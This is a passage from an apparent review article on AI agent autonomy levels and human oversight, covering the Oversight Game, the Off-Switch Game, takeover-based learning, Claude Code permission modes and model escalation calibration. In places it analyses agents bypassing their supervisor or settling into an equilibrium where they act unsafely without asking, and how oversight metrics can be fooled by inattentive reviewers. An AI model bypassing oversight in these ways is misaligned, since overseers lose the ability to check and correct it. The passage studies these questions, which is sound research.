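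A further theorem states that the trained learning agent, driving alone, performs worse than the person by at most 4ε / (1 − γ)². The printed proof omits a minus sign, which leads to the conclusion that the agent outperforms the person by that amount, so a worse reward model would guarantee a better driver. The theorem can be repaired if the trained agent no longer triggers any requests. The combined policy is then the agent's own, so the first guarantee applies directly, provided that the gating agent's values are up to date.

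### Results with simulated and human supervisors

Xue and colleagues first tested their method on three simulated walking robots, using trained programs of low, medium and high skill in place of human supervisors. On a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, their method averaged 94, 118 and 87. RLIF, which also penalizes the action before a takeover but lets the supervisor decide when to step in, averaged 92, 83 and 16.

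These simulated supervisors moved imperfectly, but the software generated their judgments from the true reward and a trained value function. The tests therefore mostly depend on the assumption that people judge well, which is the assumption that most needs testing. Teegavarapu and colleagues also found that the ranking of learning methods can change with the rule for when a simulated supervisor steps in.

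The experiments with people used MetaDrive. The participants were students who knew little or nothing about the simulator, and the researchers added random control delays and sped up the simulation at times to imitate remote driving. Each method had 20,000 steps:

| Method | Steps needing a person's attention | Safety violations in training | Successful test trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-gated shared autonomy | 7,900 | 51 | 40% |
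| RLIF | 20,000 | 63 | 19% |
| Proxy value propagation | 20,000 | 64 | 17% |

Three earlier methods in which software requests the takeovers each succeeded on at most 6% of test trips. Participants rated the concentration they needed at 1.6 out of 5 for agent-gated shared autonomy and 4.5 for proxy value propagation.

This is good evidence that the method copes better with inexperienced supervisors. The method's agent still drove poorly, with 5.8 safety violations per test trip, compared with 3.9 for RLIF. Proxy value propagation had done far better in Cai and colleagues' experiment, with a 46% success rate after half as many steps. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the gap suggests that the supervisor's skill and controls can matter as much as the algorithm.

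### Who changes the level

In proxy value propagation, the car switches between supervised autonomy and no autonomy, and only the supervisor can switch it either way. In agent-gated shared autonomy, the gating agent starts each takeover, and control returns to the car after a fixed number of steps. Nobody has to watch between takeovers, so the car is then driving at what the competence-aware system calls unsupervised autonomy.

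Peng and colleagues object to letting the software decide when to ask for help, because a person inside the car would be exposed to mistakes they couldn't prevent. But constantly watching the software is tiring. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) describes an agent that learns to ask for help when a human supervisor would have intervened. Xue and colleagues avoid imitating people's takeover decisions because those decisions can also be wrong.

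### What a falling takeover rate means

When a supervisor takes over less often, the agent may have improved, or the supervisor may have stopped paying attention. Peng and colleagues' own analysis separates the two. They bound the expected discounted number of actions that go against the supervisor's intentions during training by:

(κ + εψ) / (1 − γ)

Here ψ is the takeover rate, κ is the probability at each step that the agent does something undesired and the supervisor fails to step in, and ε is the supervisor's own error rate. The printed assumption averages ε over all states, but the proof works only if it holds during takeovers, when people may make more mistakes. A lower ψ reduces the bound only if κ doesn't rise.

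Suppose that every takeover responds to a bad action:

| Situation | Bad actions by the agent | Share the supervisor catches | Takeover rate | Bad actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 20% | 95% | 19% | 1% |
| Better agent | 5% | 95% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| Less attentive supervisor | 20% | 23.75% | 4.75% | 15.25% |

The better agent and the less attentive supervisor lower the takeover rate by the same amount. But with ε = 2% and γ = 0.99, the bound is 0.35 in the first case and 15.3 in the second. Inattention also affects what the agent learns, because proxy value propagation treats driving without a takeover as acceptable.

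Drivers sometimes take over for reasons other than bad driving. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites a study of everyday driving in which most takeovers started by drivers were adjustments to suit their own preferences. The takeover rate can also change with the supervisor, as the differences between the two safety drivers suggest.

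The simplest check is to test the agent without a supervisor at regular intervals. Cai and colleagues plot the success rate in these tests alongside the takeover rate and safety violations in training. If success rises as takeovers fall, the agent is improving. A program can also replace the human supervisor, as in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). This rules out lapses of attention, but it can't show how a person would behave.

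Neither check measures κ for a human supervisor. In a simulator, an experimenter could measure it by making the car attempt an obviously bad action at random moments and counting how many the supervisor stops. A takeover rate of 4.75% would imply that about 5% of the agent's actions are bad if the supervisor stops 38 of 40 planted mistakes, but about 19% if the supervisor stops only 10. Both estimates assume that planted mistakes are as noticeable as real ones. Planting mistakes would be dangerous on a real road, but independent reviewers could watch recordings and mark the moments when someone should have taken over.

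In Li and colleagues' campus experiment, takeovers jumped when the traffic got harder. This is a weaker check of the same kind, since it shows that the driver was still reacting. In agent-gated shared autonomy, a falling rate of requests could instead mean that the gating agent has stopped recognizing danger. Planted mistakes would reveal this too, but the experimenter would have to count the gating agent's requests instead of the person's reactions.

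## The Oversight Game: an agent that may act or ask

A request for oversight helps only if the supervisor looks at what the agent proposes. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) therefore gives both sides a choice. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the supervisor either trusts the agent or checks its proposal. Both can learn from the results. Overman and Bayati published the model in October 2025, revised it in February 2026 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML later that year.

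### The Off-Switch Game

The Oversight Game extends an earlier one-decision model from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). In that model, a robot aims to maximize value for its supervisor. It has one possible action, and only the supervisor knows the action's value, U. The robot can act at once, which bypasses its off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the supervisor to either allow it or switch the robot off.

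Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that U is 10 and a 40% chance that it is −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the supervisor allows the action only when it is good, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. In general, the advantage of waiting over the robot's best other option is:

Δ = min{P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]}

In this example, Δ is the smaller of 6 and 4. If the supervisor always judges correctly, Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks both good and bad outcomes are possible. A robot that is certain about U gains nothing by waiting.

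Supervisors also make mistakes. Suppose this one allows 73% of good actions and 27% of bad ones. Waiting is then worth 3.3, still more than the 2 from acting at once. But if the robot is 90% sure the action is good, acting is worth 8 and waiting only 6.3, so the robot bypasses its supervisor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes right, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

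### Play, ask, trust or oversee

The Oversight Game starts with a Markov decision process and a pretrained agent whose policy, σ, stays fixed. An added control layer chooses at each step between "play", which carries out the agent's action, and "ask". At the same moment, the supervisor chooses between "trust" and "oversee". The two choices determine the action that takes effect:

| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
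|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | σ(s) | σ(s) |
| Agent asks | σ(s) | Over(s, σ(s)) |

Over(s, σ(s)) is the supervisor's correction. It can keep the proposed action, replace it or shut the system down. If T is the transition function of the original task and a_exec is the action from the table, the transition rule is:

- If a_exec is an ordinary action: P(s′) = T(s, a_exec, s′)
- If a_exec is a shutdown: P(s_off) = 1

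The system never leaves the state s_off, where both sides receive a reward of 0.

Playing corresponds to unsupervised autonomy in the competence-aware system. Asking resembles verified autonomy, except that the supervisor can allow the action without examining it.

The Off-Switch Game is the special case of the Oversight Game with one decision and a supervisor who always oversees, and who can only allow the action or shut the system down. Its robot waits because it is uncertain about what its supervisor values, while the agent in the Oversight Game uses rewards and penalties to learn when asking is worthwhile.

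The supervisor can't override an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati justify this on practical grounds, since people can't monitor every decision in real time and an agent that never acts without permission can't automate anything. The game's structure also requires it, because if "oversee" worked against a playing agent, the two rows of the table would be identical and asking would make no difference.

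This is still a serious restriction. Under the table, the human cannot intervene when the agent plays, although Overman and Bayati's October version describes human intervention as "always an immediate possibility". If a car pulls out in front of a van without asking, a supervisor who sees the van can do nothing until the car next asks. Safety therefore depends on the agent asking in the right places.

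### The local alignment theorem

An agent may switch from asking to acting on its own because this raises its expected reward. Overman and Bayati's main theorem gives conditions under which the switch can't make the supervisor worse off.

The theorem applies to Markov potential games, which Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, defined for any number of players. In such a game, a single function Φ, the potential, tracks what each player gains or loses by changing its own policy. If player i changes its policy from π_i to π_i′ and the others keep theirs, then from every starting state:

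V_i(π_i′, others) − V_i(π_i, others) = Φ(π_i′, others) − Φ(π_i, others)

The difference between V_i and Φ therefore doesn't depend on player i's own policy. For an agent A and a supervisor H, this means that:

V_A = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_A(π_H)

V_H = Φ(π_A, π_H) + U_H(π_A)

U_H is the part of the supervisor's value that only the agent's policy can change. The ask-burden assumption is that U_H doesn't fall when the agent switches from ask to play in one state. In other words, the supervisor gets no benefit from being asked beyond what Φ already includes.

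The proof is short. Let Δ stand for the change when the agent makes this switch and everything else stays the same. U_A depends only on the supervisor's policy, so ΔV_A = ΔΦ. If the switch doesn't lower the agent's value, then ΔΦ ≥ 0. The ask-burden assumption gives ΔU_H ≥ 0, so ΔV_H = ΔΦ + ΔU_H ≥ 0. ∎

For example, suppose a car asks to pass a truck on a clear street. Passing is worth 4 to both the car and its supervisor, and waiting is worth 2 to both, but the overcautious supervisor always makes the car wait. Answering the request lowers the supervisor's value by 1. If the car plays instead, passing without asking, its value rises from 2 to 4 and the supervisor's rises from 1 to 4. But if the supervisor is a remote operator who gains 3 per request instead of losing 1, the same switch lowers the operator's value from 5 to 4. The ask-burden assumption excludes that case.

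The theorem is trivial if both sides share one reward, because V_A and V_H are then equal under every policy and whatever raises one raises the other. Overman and Bayati use a shared reward as their main way to satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the theorem is nontrivial only if other cases also satisfy them.

They offer one such case, in which the supervisor's only correction is a shutdown and each request costs the supervisor c. Let q be the probability that the supervisor oversees in the state, and let W_A and W_H be the values to each side of letting the action go ahead. They derive:

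U_H(play) − U_H(ask) = q(W_H − W_A) + c

This is at least zero if W_H ≥ W_A, which the paper assumes. However, the derivation also assumes that the game is a Markov potential game, where the left side can't depend on the supervisor's policy, which includes q. If the agent never returns to the same state, W_H must therefore equal W_A, which means the supervisor and the agent value the outcome equally. Over several steps, even the cost c can stop the game from being a Markov potential game, because a shutdown now prevents later requests. Leonardos and colleagues had already found that a game can fail to be a Markov potential game even if every state is a potential game by itself.

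A weaker guarantee applies when the two sides' rewards differ slightly. If each side's reward at every step is within κ of a common reward, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the supervisor's value by at most 4κ / (1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With κ = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the supervisor could lose up to 200. A safety violation in Overman and Bayati's gridworld carries a penalty of 50, so a bound of 200 is very weak.

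### As little oversight as safety allows

For the shared reward, Overman and Bayati use only quantities that a supervisor could specify without understanding the agent's task:

R = −λ[unsafe action] − c_ask[agent asks] − c_over[supervisor oversees]

Each bracket equals 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. A beginner who uses a coding agent might not know how to write the program but could still list "deletes important files" as unsafe.

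A safe policy never incurs the penalty λ, so the safe policy with the highest reward is the one with the lowest expected discounted cost of asking and overseeing. This minimum-oversight result assumes that the supervisor can always replace an unsafe action or shut the system down.

The penalty λ must be large enough that a violation is never worthwhile. In the October version, λ must exceed (c_ask + c_over) / (1 − γ). With the gridworld's costs of 0.1 and 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this threshold is 15. For policies that act partly at random, the February version divides the threshold by η, a lower bound on the probability that an unsafe policy ever commits a violation.

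This correction isn't enough, because the proof doesn't discount violations that happen late. Suppose a pretrained agent runs forever and picks an unsafe action once in 1,000 steps. A violation is certain eventually, so η = 1 and the threshold stays at 15. With λ = 50, letting the agent play forever reduces the expected reward by 50 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 5. Checking and correcting it at every step reduces the reward by 0.15 / 0.01 = 15, so the policy with the highest reward allows the violations. For checking to give the higher reward, λ would have to exceed 150.

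Overman and Bayati also limit how much the corrections can harm the original task. Suppose that making one correction and then returning to σ loses at most ε compared with following σ throughout. If nobody shuts the system down, the total loss is at most ε / (1 − γ), because the agent loses at most ε at each step and later losses are discounted. With ε = 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the bound is 10. The unsafe agent in the October gridworld earned about 5.2 in total, so this bound would allow it to lose everything it earned.

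### When playing and trusting reinforce each other

The minimum-oversight result applies to the best joint policy, but the two sides may learn a different one. Leonardos and colleagues prove that players who each improve their own policy by gradient steps approach a Nash policy, where no player can do better by changing only their own policy. A game can have several Nash policies, some much worse than others.

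The Oversight Game has a bad one. With the gridworld's costs, these are the shared rewards for one step in a state where σ proposes an unsafe action:

| | Supervisor trusts | Supervisor oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.05 |
| Agent asks | −50.10 | −0.15 |

If the agent plays and the supervisor trusts, neither can improve the result alone. Asking a supervisor who doesn't check loses 0.1, and overseeing an agent that doesn't ask loses 0.05. The local alignment theorem still holds, because both sides gain 0.1 when the agent switches from ask to play with a trusting supervisor. The theorem can therefore hold even when a violation occurs every time.

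Whether learning gets stuck there depends on where it starts. In this example, the agent benefits from asking when the supervisor oversees more than 0.2% of the time, so two learners that start by choosing at random will almost certainly find the safe combination. Learning is more likely to get stuck if the supervisor starts out trusting the agent completely.

### Tests in a gridworld

Overman and Bayati first tested the shared reward in a simulated 15-by-15 grid. They trained an agent to walk from one corner to the opposite one, froze its policy, and then declared a random 25% of the open squares forbidden. Following its frozen policy, the agent walked through them. When the agent asked and the simulated supervisor oversaw, the system took a random safe action, to represent a supervisor who recognizes danger but doesn't know the best route.

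The agent's control layer and the simulated supervisor then learned separately when to ask and when to oversee. At first, both intervened often. After about 3,500 rounds of training, they began to stop intervening in the safe areas. The final path avoided the forbidden squares and reached the goal, but it was longer, partly because random corrections are inefficient.

The February version includes a similar test in which the hazards are lava. The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero, with an intervention rate of 28.2%. In a variant of this test, only the agent was penalized for asking (0.05) and only the supervisor was penalized for overseeing (0.5). They still learned to avoid every violation. The agent asked at about 40% of steps and the supervisor oversaw at about 32%, so at least 8% of steps included a request that the supervisor didn't check.

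### Tests on 144 tool-use tasks

The larger experiment uses ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 scenarios in which a language-model agent uses tools such as email. In one, a user asks the agent to give party guests access to a smart lock from 8 PM, but doesn't specify which emails count as invitations or when the access should end.

Overman and Bayati had Claude Opus 4.5 turn each scenario into a small decision process with about ten states, of which two on average were risky. They used 114 scenarios for training and held out 30 for testing. Two copies of the language model Qwen3-30B played the agent and the supervisor, and each learned separately. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 3, and a violation carried a penalty of between 18 and 50.

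For the smart lock, the expected reward is −32 if the agent always plays and about −18 if it asks and the human oversees at every step. Overman and Bayati give +21 for asking only in the two risky states, but that figure leaves out half the penalty for the checks and the 30% chance that the first check ends the task early. Including both lowers the expected reward to between 10.5 and 12.6, which is still clearly the highest of the three.

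These are the average results over ten runs:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks in risky states | About 85% | 99.4% |
| Supervisor oversees in risky states | About 85% | 99.8% |
| Agent asks in safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Supervisor oversees in safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% |

Overman and Bayati report that the agent asked in 99.2% of risky states on average, but their ten runs average 99.4%. The rates in safe states varied more, and in one run the agent asked in 19.3% of them. They describe the ten as their "successful" runs and don't report whether any others failed.

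Training was effective at removing unnecessary requests. It changed less in the risky states, because the models already asked and oversaw in most of them. Their prompts instructed them to do so when a task was ambiguous or an action could be harmful, and the descriptions of risky states often pointed out the problem. One reads, "User said 'tonight starting 8PM' but no end time." A deployed agent may have to notice the missing end time itself.

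No person took part in either experiment. The language model that played the supervisor didn't get tired or annoyed, and the environment guaranteed that every check in a risky state prevented the violation. Real corrections are less reliable, as Teegavarapu and colleagues found when people corrected a robot arm. The risky states were also fixed in advance, based on the benchmark's notes and Claude's judgment. A dangerous state that neither covered would count as safe, and the agent would learn not to ask there.

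The models' high initial rates also kept them away from the bad Nash policy. In the smart lock's first risky state, playing has an expected penalty of 0.8 × 40 = 32, and asking has a penalty of 3. Ignoring later rewards, asking is worthwhile only if the supervisor oversees more than about 9% of the time. The simulated supervisor started at about 85%, but a person who approves requests by habit could oversee less than 9% of the time, and the agent would then learn to stop asking.

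The training credited each choice only with the reward from the same step. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the models can learn to account for later consequences, which is the main thing the Oversight Game adds to a one-shot model.

### When each side has private information

In the original Off-Switch Game, the robot has no information that its supervisor lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that without this assumption, a helpful assistant may do better by not asking. In their example, an assistant has code that deletes files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

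| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell which code it has, so the user's best rule is to let the code run only on version 2.0, for an average value of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average is (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. The assistant does better by sometimes bypassing the user, even though they share a goal and the user is perfectly rational. If it could tell the user which code it had, the user could decide correctly every time, and the average would be 2.

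*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, July 2026) adds private information on both sides to the Oversight Game. The model is a contextual bandit, so each round presents a new situation that earlier actions don't affect. Only what the two sides have learned carries over.

Tong's example is a warehouse robot that proposes a fast grasp from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect whether the shelf is sound, which the supervisor can't see from the floor. The supervisor knows how much accidents matter compared with speed, but the robot doesn't. For a supervisor who cares about accidents, the grasp is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken.

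The supervisor initially estimates a 30% chance that the shelf is broken. The grasp seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the supervisor would allow it. A request carries a penalty of 100. If the supervisor wouldn't treat a request as a sign of danger, asking would add the penalty without changing the decision, so the robot doesn't ask and brings down the shelf. This is the bad Nash policy again, but here the supervisor has a sensible reason to trust the robot.

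Now suppose both sides understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken. The request raises the supervisor's estimate from 30% to 100%, and the supervisor stops the grasp. Let q be the initial probability of a broken shelf and b the probability that the supervisor cares about accidents. Compared with always playing, the average gain is:

q[b(840 − c_over) − 100]

With q = 0.3, b = 0.5 and free oversight, the gain is 96. Asking is worthwhile if b is above about 0.12, however rare broken shelves are, because q multiplies the whole bracket and so changes only the size of the gain. Tong proves that this is the best joint policy when there are two kinds of shelf and two kinds of supervisor, one of whom never wants to stop the grasp. Asking about sound shelves too would cost more and make the request uninformative.

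If the supervisor ignores what a request implies, oversight happens only when q is above 430 / 1,270, or about 0.34. The accident is therefore avoidable but happens anyway whenever b is above 0.12 and q is at or below 0.34.

A request can still be informative if the robot sometimes asks about sound shelves, but how often it can do so depends on how common broken shelves are. If 30% of shelves are broken, a request raises the supervisor's estimate of the chance that the shelf is broken above 34% as long as the robot asks about fewer than 84% of sound shelves. If 5% are broken, the limit is about 10%. These limits quantify a concern in the conference summary of *The Oversight Game*, that people stop giving useful answers to an AI that asks too often.

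Over repeated rounds, the supervisor can also learn from accidents. The mildest outcome of grasping from a broken shelf is a normal pick followed by instability, and even that is twice as likely with a broken shelf as with a sound one. Seeing it raises the supervisor's estimate from 30% to 46%, so one bad grasp is enough to make the supervisor start overseeing. Learning takes longer if outcomes are less revealing. Tong proves that the expected number of bad grasps before the supervisor starts to oversee is between L/D and (L + M)/D. L is the distance from the current estimate to the threshold, measured in log odds, D is the average information from one grasp, and M is the most that one outcome can raise the log odds. If a broken shelf raised the chance of a visible fault only from 45% to 55%, the expected number would be between 9 and 19.

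The robot can instead ask even though it expects the supervisor to allow the current grasp. The supervisor chooses before seeing the request, so the first bad grasp still happens, but the supervisor takes the request into account from the next round on. With a discount factor γ, always asking about broken shelves is better than always playing if b is above 0.12/γ, which is about 0.13 for γ = 0.9.

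These results depend on the robot and the supervisor sharing one payoff. A robot with its own reward for completed grasps might not ask about a broken shelf, and a supervisor who knew this couldn't take silence as a sign of safety. Tong leaves open which policy is best over many rounds, and whether the results extend to actions with lasting physical effects, such as a fallen shelf that still blocks the aisle in the next round.

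## Autonomy levels in language-model agents

A language-model coding agent can read and change files and run commands on its user's computer. The user is usually the supervisor and may have to judge dozens or hundreds of actions in a working day. Overrides also help less than they do in a car, because a driver can still brake halfway through a maneuver, while a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone has read it. Control over these agents therefore depends heavily on what the user approves beforehand.

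### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's level by the role of its user. They illustrate the levels with one agent that always has the same model, tools and request, which is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Only the user's role changes. The last column gives the closest level in the competence-aware system:

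| Level | User's role | What the user does | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and does the work, with help on request | No autonomy, or verified autonomy for the agent's suggestions |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | Supervised autonomy with takeovers |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice, and can pause the agent and request changes | Supervised autonomy without takeovers |
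| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off on consequential actions | Verified autonomy for some actions, unsupervised for the rest |
| 5 | Observer | Reads activity logs and can only switch the agent off | Unsupervised autonomy |

The autonomy levels for language-model agents differ from Basich and colleagues' model in several places. When the user is a collaborator, for example, the user analyzes data while the agent reads and summarizes reports. The model puts either the user or the agent in control at each step, so it can't represent both working at once.

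A consultant's answers don't fit the competence-aware system's four signals either, because those signals can't express instructions. For example, if the agent presents its plan and the user replies that the data analysis should wait, the reply is a new instruction.

"Approver" describes a whole task, whereas a level of autonomy in the competence-aware system applies to one action. For example, a user might require approval whenever the agent reaches a login screen and let it do everything else alone. This corresponds to an autonomy profile, κ, that sets different limits for different actions.

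An observer can use the off-switch to end the task but not to take control of it. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) adapts the five roles for regulated work such as public administration, but allows the observer to intervene. Two agents labeled "Level 5" can therefore give a person very different amounts of control.

Safin and Balta also distinguish checkpoints from escalation. A checkpoint always stops the agent at a fixed step, such as before it writes to an official record. With escalation, the agent stops when it judges that it can't or shouldn't continue. A checkpoint works even if the agent is overconfident, but someone has to foresee where it will be needed.

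### Permission modes in a coding agent

Coding products let users choose among similar arrangements with a setting. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, listed six modes in December 2026:

| Mode | What the agent does without asking | Closest level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reads files in its working directories | Verified autonomy for most edits, commands and network access |
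| Accept edits | Also edits files and runs common file commands | Verified autonomy for most other actions |
| Plan | Reads files, and runs commands that pass an automatic check where one is available | Verified autonomy for the plan as a whole |
| Auto | Everything, with background safety checks | Verified autonomy, with software as the supervisor |
| Don't ask | Reads files and uses tools approved in advance; the product refuses almost everything else | Unsupervised autonomy within a strict profile |
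| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Supervised or unsupervised autonomy |

The level depends on what the user does as well as on the mode. In bypass mode, a user is supervising the agent if they follow the screen and are ready to interrupt, but not if they have left the computer. Users can also add rules that block particular tools in every mode. These rules work like fixed limits in κ.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. By December, interactive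 sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code started in auto mode by default.

### What an agent can do and what it may do

A level can describe what an agent is able to do alone or what its owner lets it do. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate the two separately for use at ExxonMobil. Their capability levels run from C1, a model or tool that returns results when called, to C5, an agent that can run an entire operation. They also define five levels of permission:

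- A1: the agent performs a single task each time a person calls it.
- A2: the agent advises, and people carry out every action.
- A3: the agent acts under human supervision.
- A4: the agent pursues a goal within fixed constraints, and nobody supervises the individual steps.
- A5: the agent makes operational decisions within policies that people set in advance.

The capability level sets the highest permission an agent can receive. Reviewers then consider the possible harm, whether people can reverse it and who is accountable, and choose a permission at which the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the developers have to redesign the application.

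Zheng and colleagues describe two systems that the company has deployed one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole repair (C4), but it runs at A3 because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data. The second answers questions for oil-field engineers. It can carry out analyses with software tools (C3), but it may only advise (A2) because wrong decisions about underground equipment can be dangerous and hard to reverse.

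Separating permission from capability is useful because upgrading the model then doesn't automatically give the agent more authority. Permission here has the same function as κ. Competence, as Basich and colleagues define it, differs from both because it also depends on the supervisor's responses and on the costs. A3 doesn't distinguish verified from supervised autonomy, since it covers both an agent that needs approval for each action and one that acts first if people can reverse the result. Zheng and colleagues also give no error or incident rates for the two systems, so the examples show how to use the method but not whether it prevents harm.

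Feng and colleagues also consider autonomy a design choice separate from capability, but their proposed test doesn't separate the two. An agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and then with increasing help, and its autonomy level depends on how little help it needs to pass. An agent that fails alone may be unable to do the task, or its designer may have made it wait for approval.

### The Digital Apprentice

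A list of levels doesn't specify what evidence should move an agent from one to the next. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for this. Their agent has a separate level for each skill, so it might answer routine customer questions alone while a person still checks every refund. Each skill is in one of four states:

| State | What the agent does | What the person does |
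|---|---|---|
| Observe-only | Watches people work and produces nothing | Guides what it infers |
| L0, sandbox | Writes isolated drafts | Reviews every draft |
| L1, draft | Proposes outputs for real use | Approves each one before it has an external effect |
| L2, autonomous | Carries out the skill under automatic monitoring | Intervenes in exceptional cases |

L1 is verified autonomy, and L2 is close to unsupervised autonomy.

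A skill moves from observe-only to the sandbox as soon as a person authorizes it after an observation period. Later promotions also need evidence. The software divides the agent's outputs into windows of N consecutive outputs and calculates the correction rate ρ for each window W:

ρ(W) = number of outputs that a person corrected / N

The skill moves up a level after window t only if all of these conditions hold:

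- ρ(Wₜ) < ρ(Wₜ₋₃), so the rate is lower than three windows earlier.
- ρ(Wₜ) is at or below a fixed limit.
- If a validated quality scorer is available, a large enough share of the outputs in the window reach its threshold.
- A person has authorized the promotion, and the system has recorded this.

For example, suppose that each window has 50 outputs, the correction rate limit is 5%, and at least 90% of outputs must reach the quality threshold. A reviewer corrects 10 outputs in the first window, then 7, 4 and 2. The correction rate falls from 20% to 4%, which meets both correction conditions. If 47 of the last 50 outputs (94%) reach the quality threshold, the skill qualifies for promotion, but it stays at its current level until a person authorizes the change.

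Demotion is automatic and needs no one's approval. If the limit is 10% and a new product leads to 8 corrections in 50 outputs, the correction rate is 16% and the skill moves down. It also moves down if the system detects too much uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs. To return, it has to meet all the conditions again and get a new authorization. Gated exploration also requires a person's permission for a new level, but has no rule for taking a level away.

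Because promotion requires fewer corrections than before, a skill that never needs a correction can't be promoted. A skill that needs corrections 4% of the time and never improves would meet both correction conditions by chance in about 36% of checks, given windows of 50 outputs.

A more serious problem is that the correction rate, like a takeover rate, also falls when the reviewer stops paying attention, so a skill can pass without improving. Weber and Taneja acknowledge this risk and recommend occasionally planting errors to check reviewers, but their formula doesn't include the results of these checks. The problem also affects demotion. At L2, a person might look at only one output in ten. Even if 30% of outputs were wrong and the person corrected every error they saw, the correction rate would be 3%, far below the demotion limit in the example.

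Weber and Taneja haven't published a test of promotion, authorization or demotion. Their pilot used 40 to 60 prompts per condition, with one language model writing answers and another scoring them from 0 to 1. Converting an expert's materials into structured guidance raised the average score from 0.717 to 0.957. When the topics changed, the score fell to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers brought it back to 0.957. The pilot shows that the software can measure and recover quality as judged by a model, but not that the rule promotes the right skills.

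### When models pass a decision to a person

An agent that asks for help only when necessary has to know when it is likely to be wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested this with eight language models. If an agent has probability p of being right, a mistake costs c_w and asking a person costs c_l, then acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w. The agent should therefore ask if:

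p < 1 − c_l / c_w

If a mistake costs four times as much as asking, the threshold is 75%.

The models predicted human decisions from four sets of records: whether guests would keep a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Each model made a prediction, then chose to act on it or pass the decision to a person. Most prompts included a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700.

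Every model asked less often as the stated accuracy rose, but the models differed greatly in how often they asked. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the accuracy at which each one would pass on half of its decisions:

| Model | Accuracy at which it asks half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
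| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A value over 100% means that the model would usually ask even if the hint implied certainty. Suppose that asking carries a penalty of 1 and a mistake carries a penalty of 4. GPT-5-mini would usually act at 60% accuracy, for an expected penalty of 1.6, while GPT-5-nano would usually ask at 85% accuracy, although acting would carry an expected penalty of only 0.6. Switching between two models from the same company could therefore change how much people supervise the agent, even if no rule changed.

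To infer each model's estimate of its own accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the hint and compared how often the model asked to its behavior with the hint. The inferred estimates averaged between 76% and 97%, while actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 cases (66%). For GPT-5-mini, the averages almost matched, but its estimates ranged from 38 points too low in one loan case to 27 points too high in one toxic-comment case. These figures are rough because some models' behavior didn't change smoothly with accuracy.

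The researchers then tried to correct the behavior. With mistakes costing four times as much as asking, the models made the right choice between acting and asking this often:

| Change | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the costs in the prompt | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| Allow more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Further training worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on examples that calculated the expected cost from the accuracy given in the hint. It then chose correctly at least 98% of the time, including on films, which the training had left out. But without the hint, it made up accuracy figures that were usually too high and was right only 48% to 68% of the time at the four-to-one cost ratio. The training taught the model to use a reliable accuracy figure, which a deployed agent often won't have.

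### Asking for help partway through

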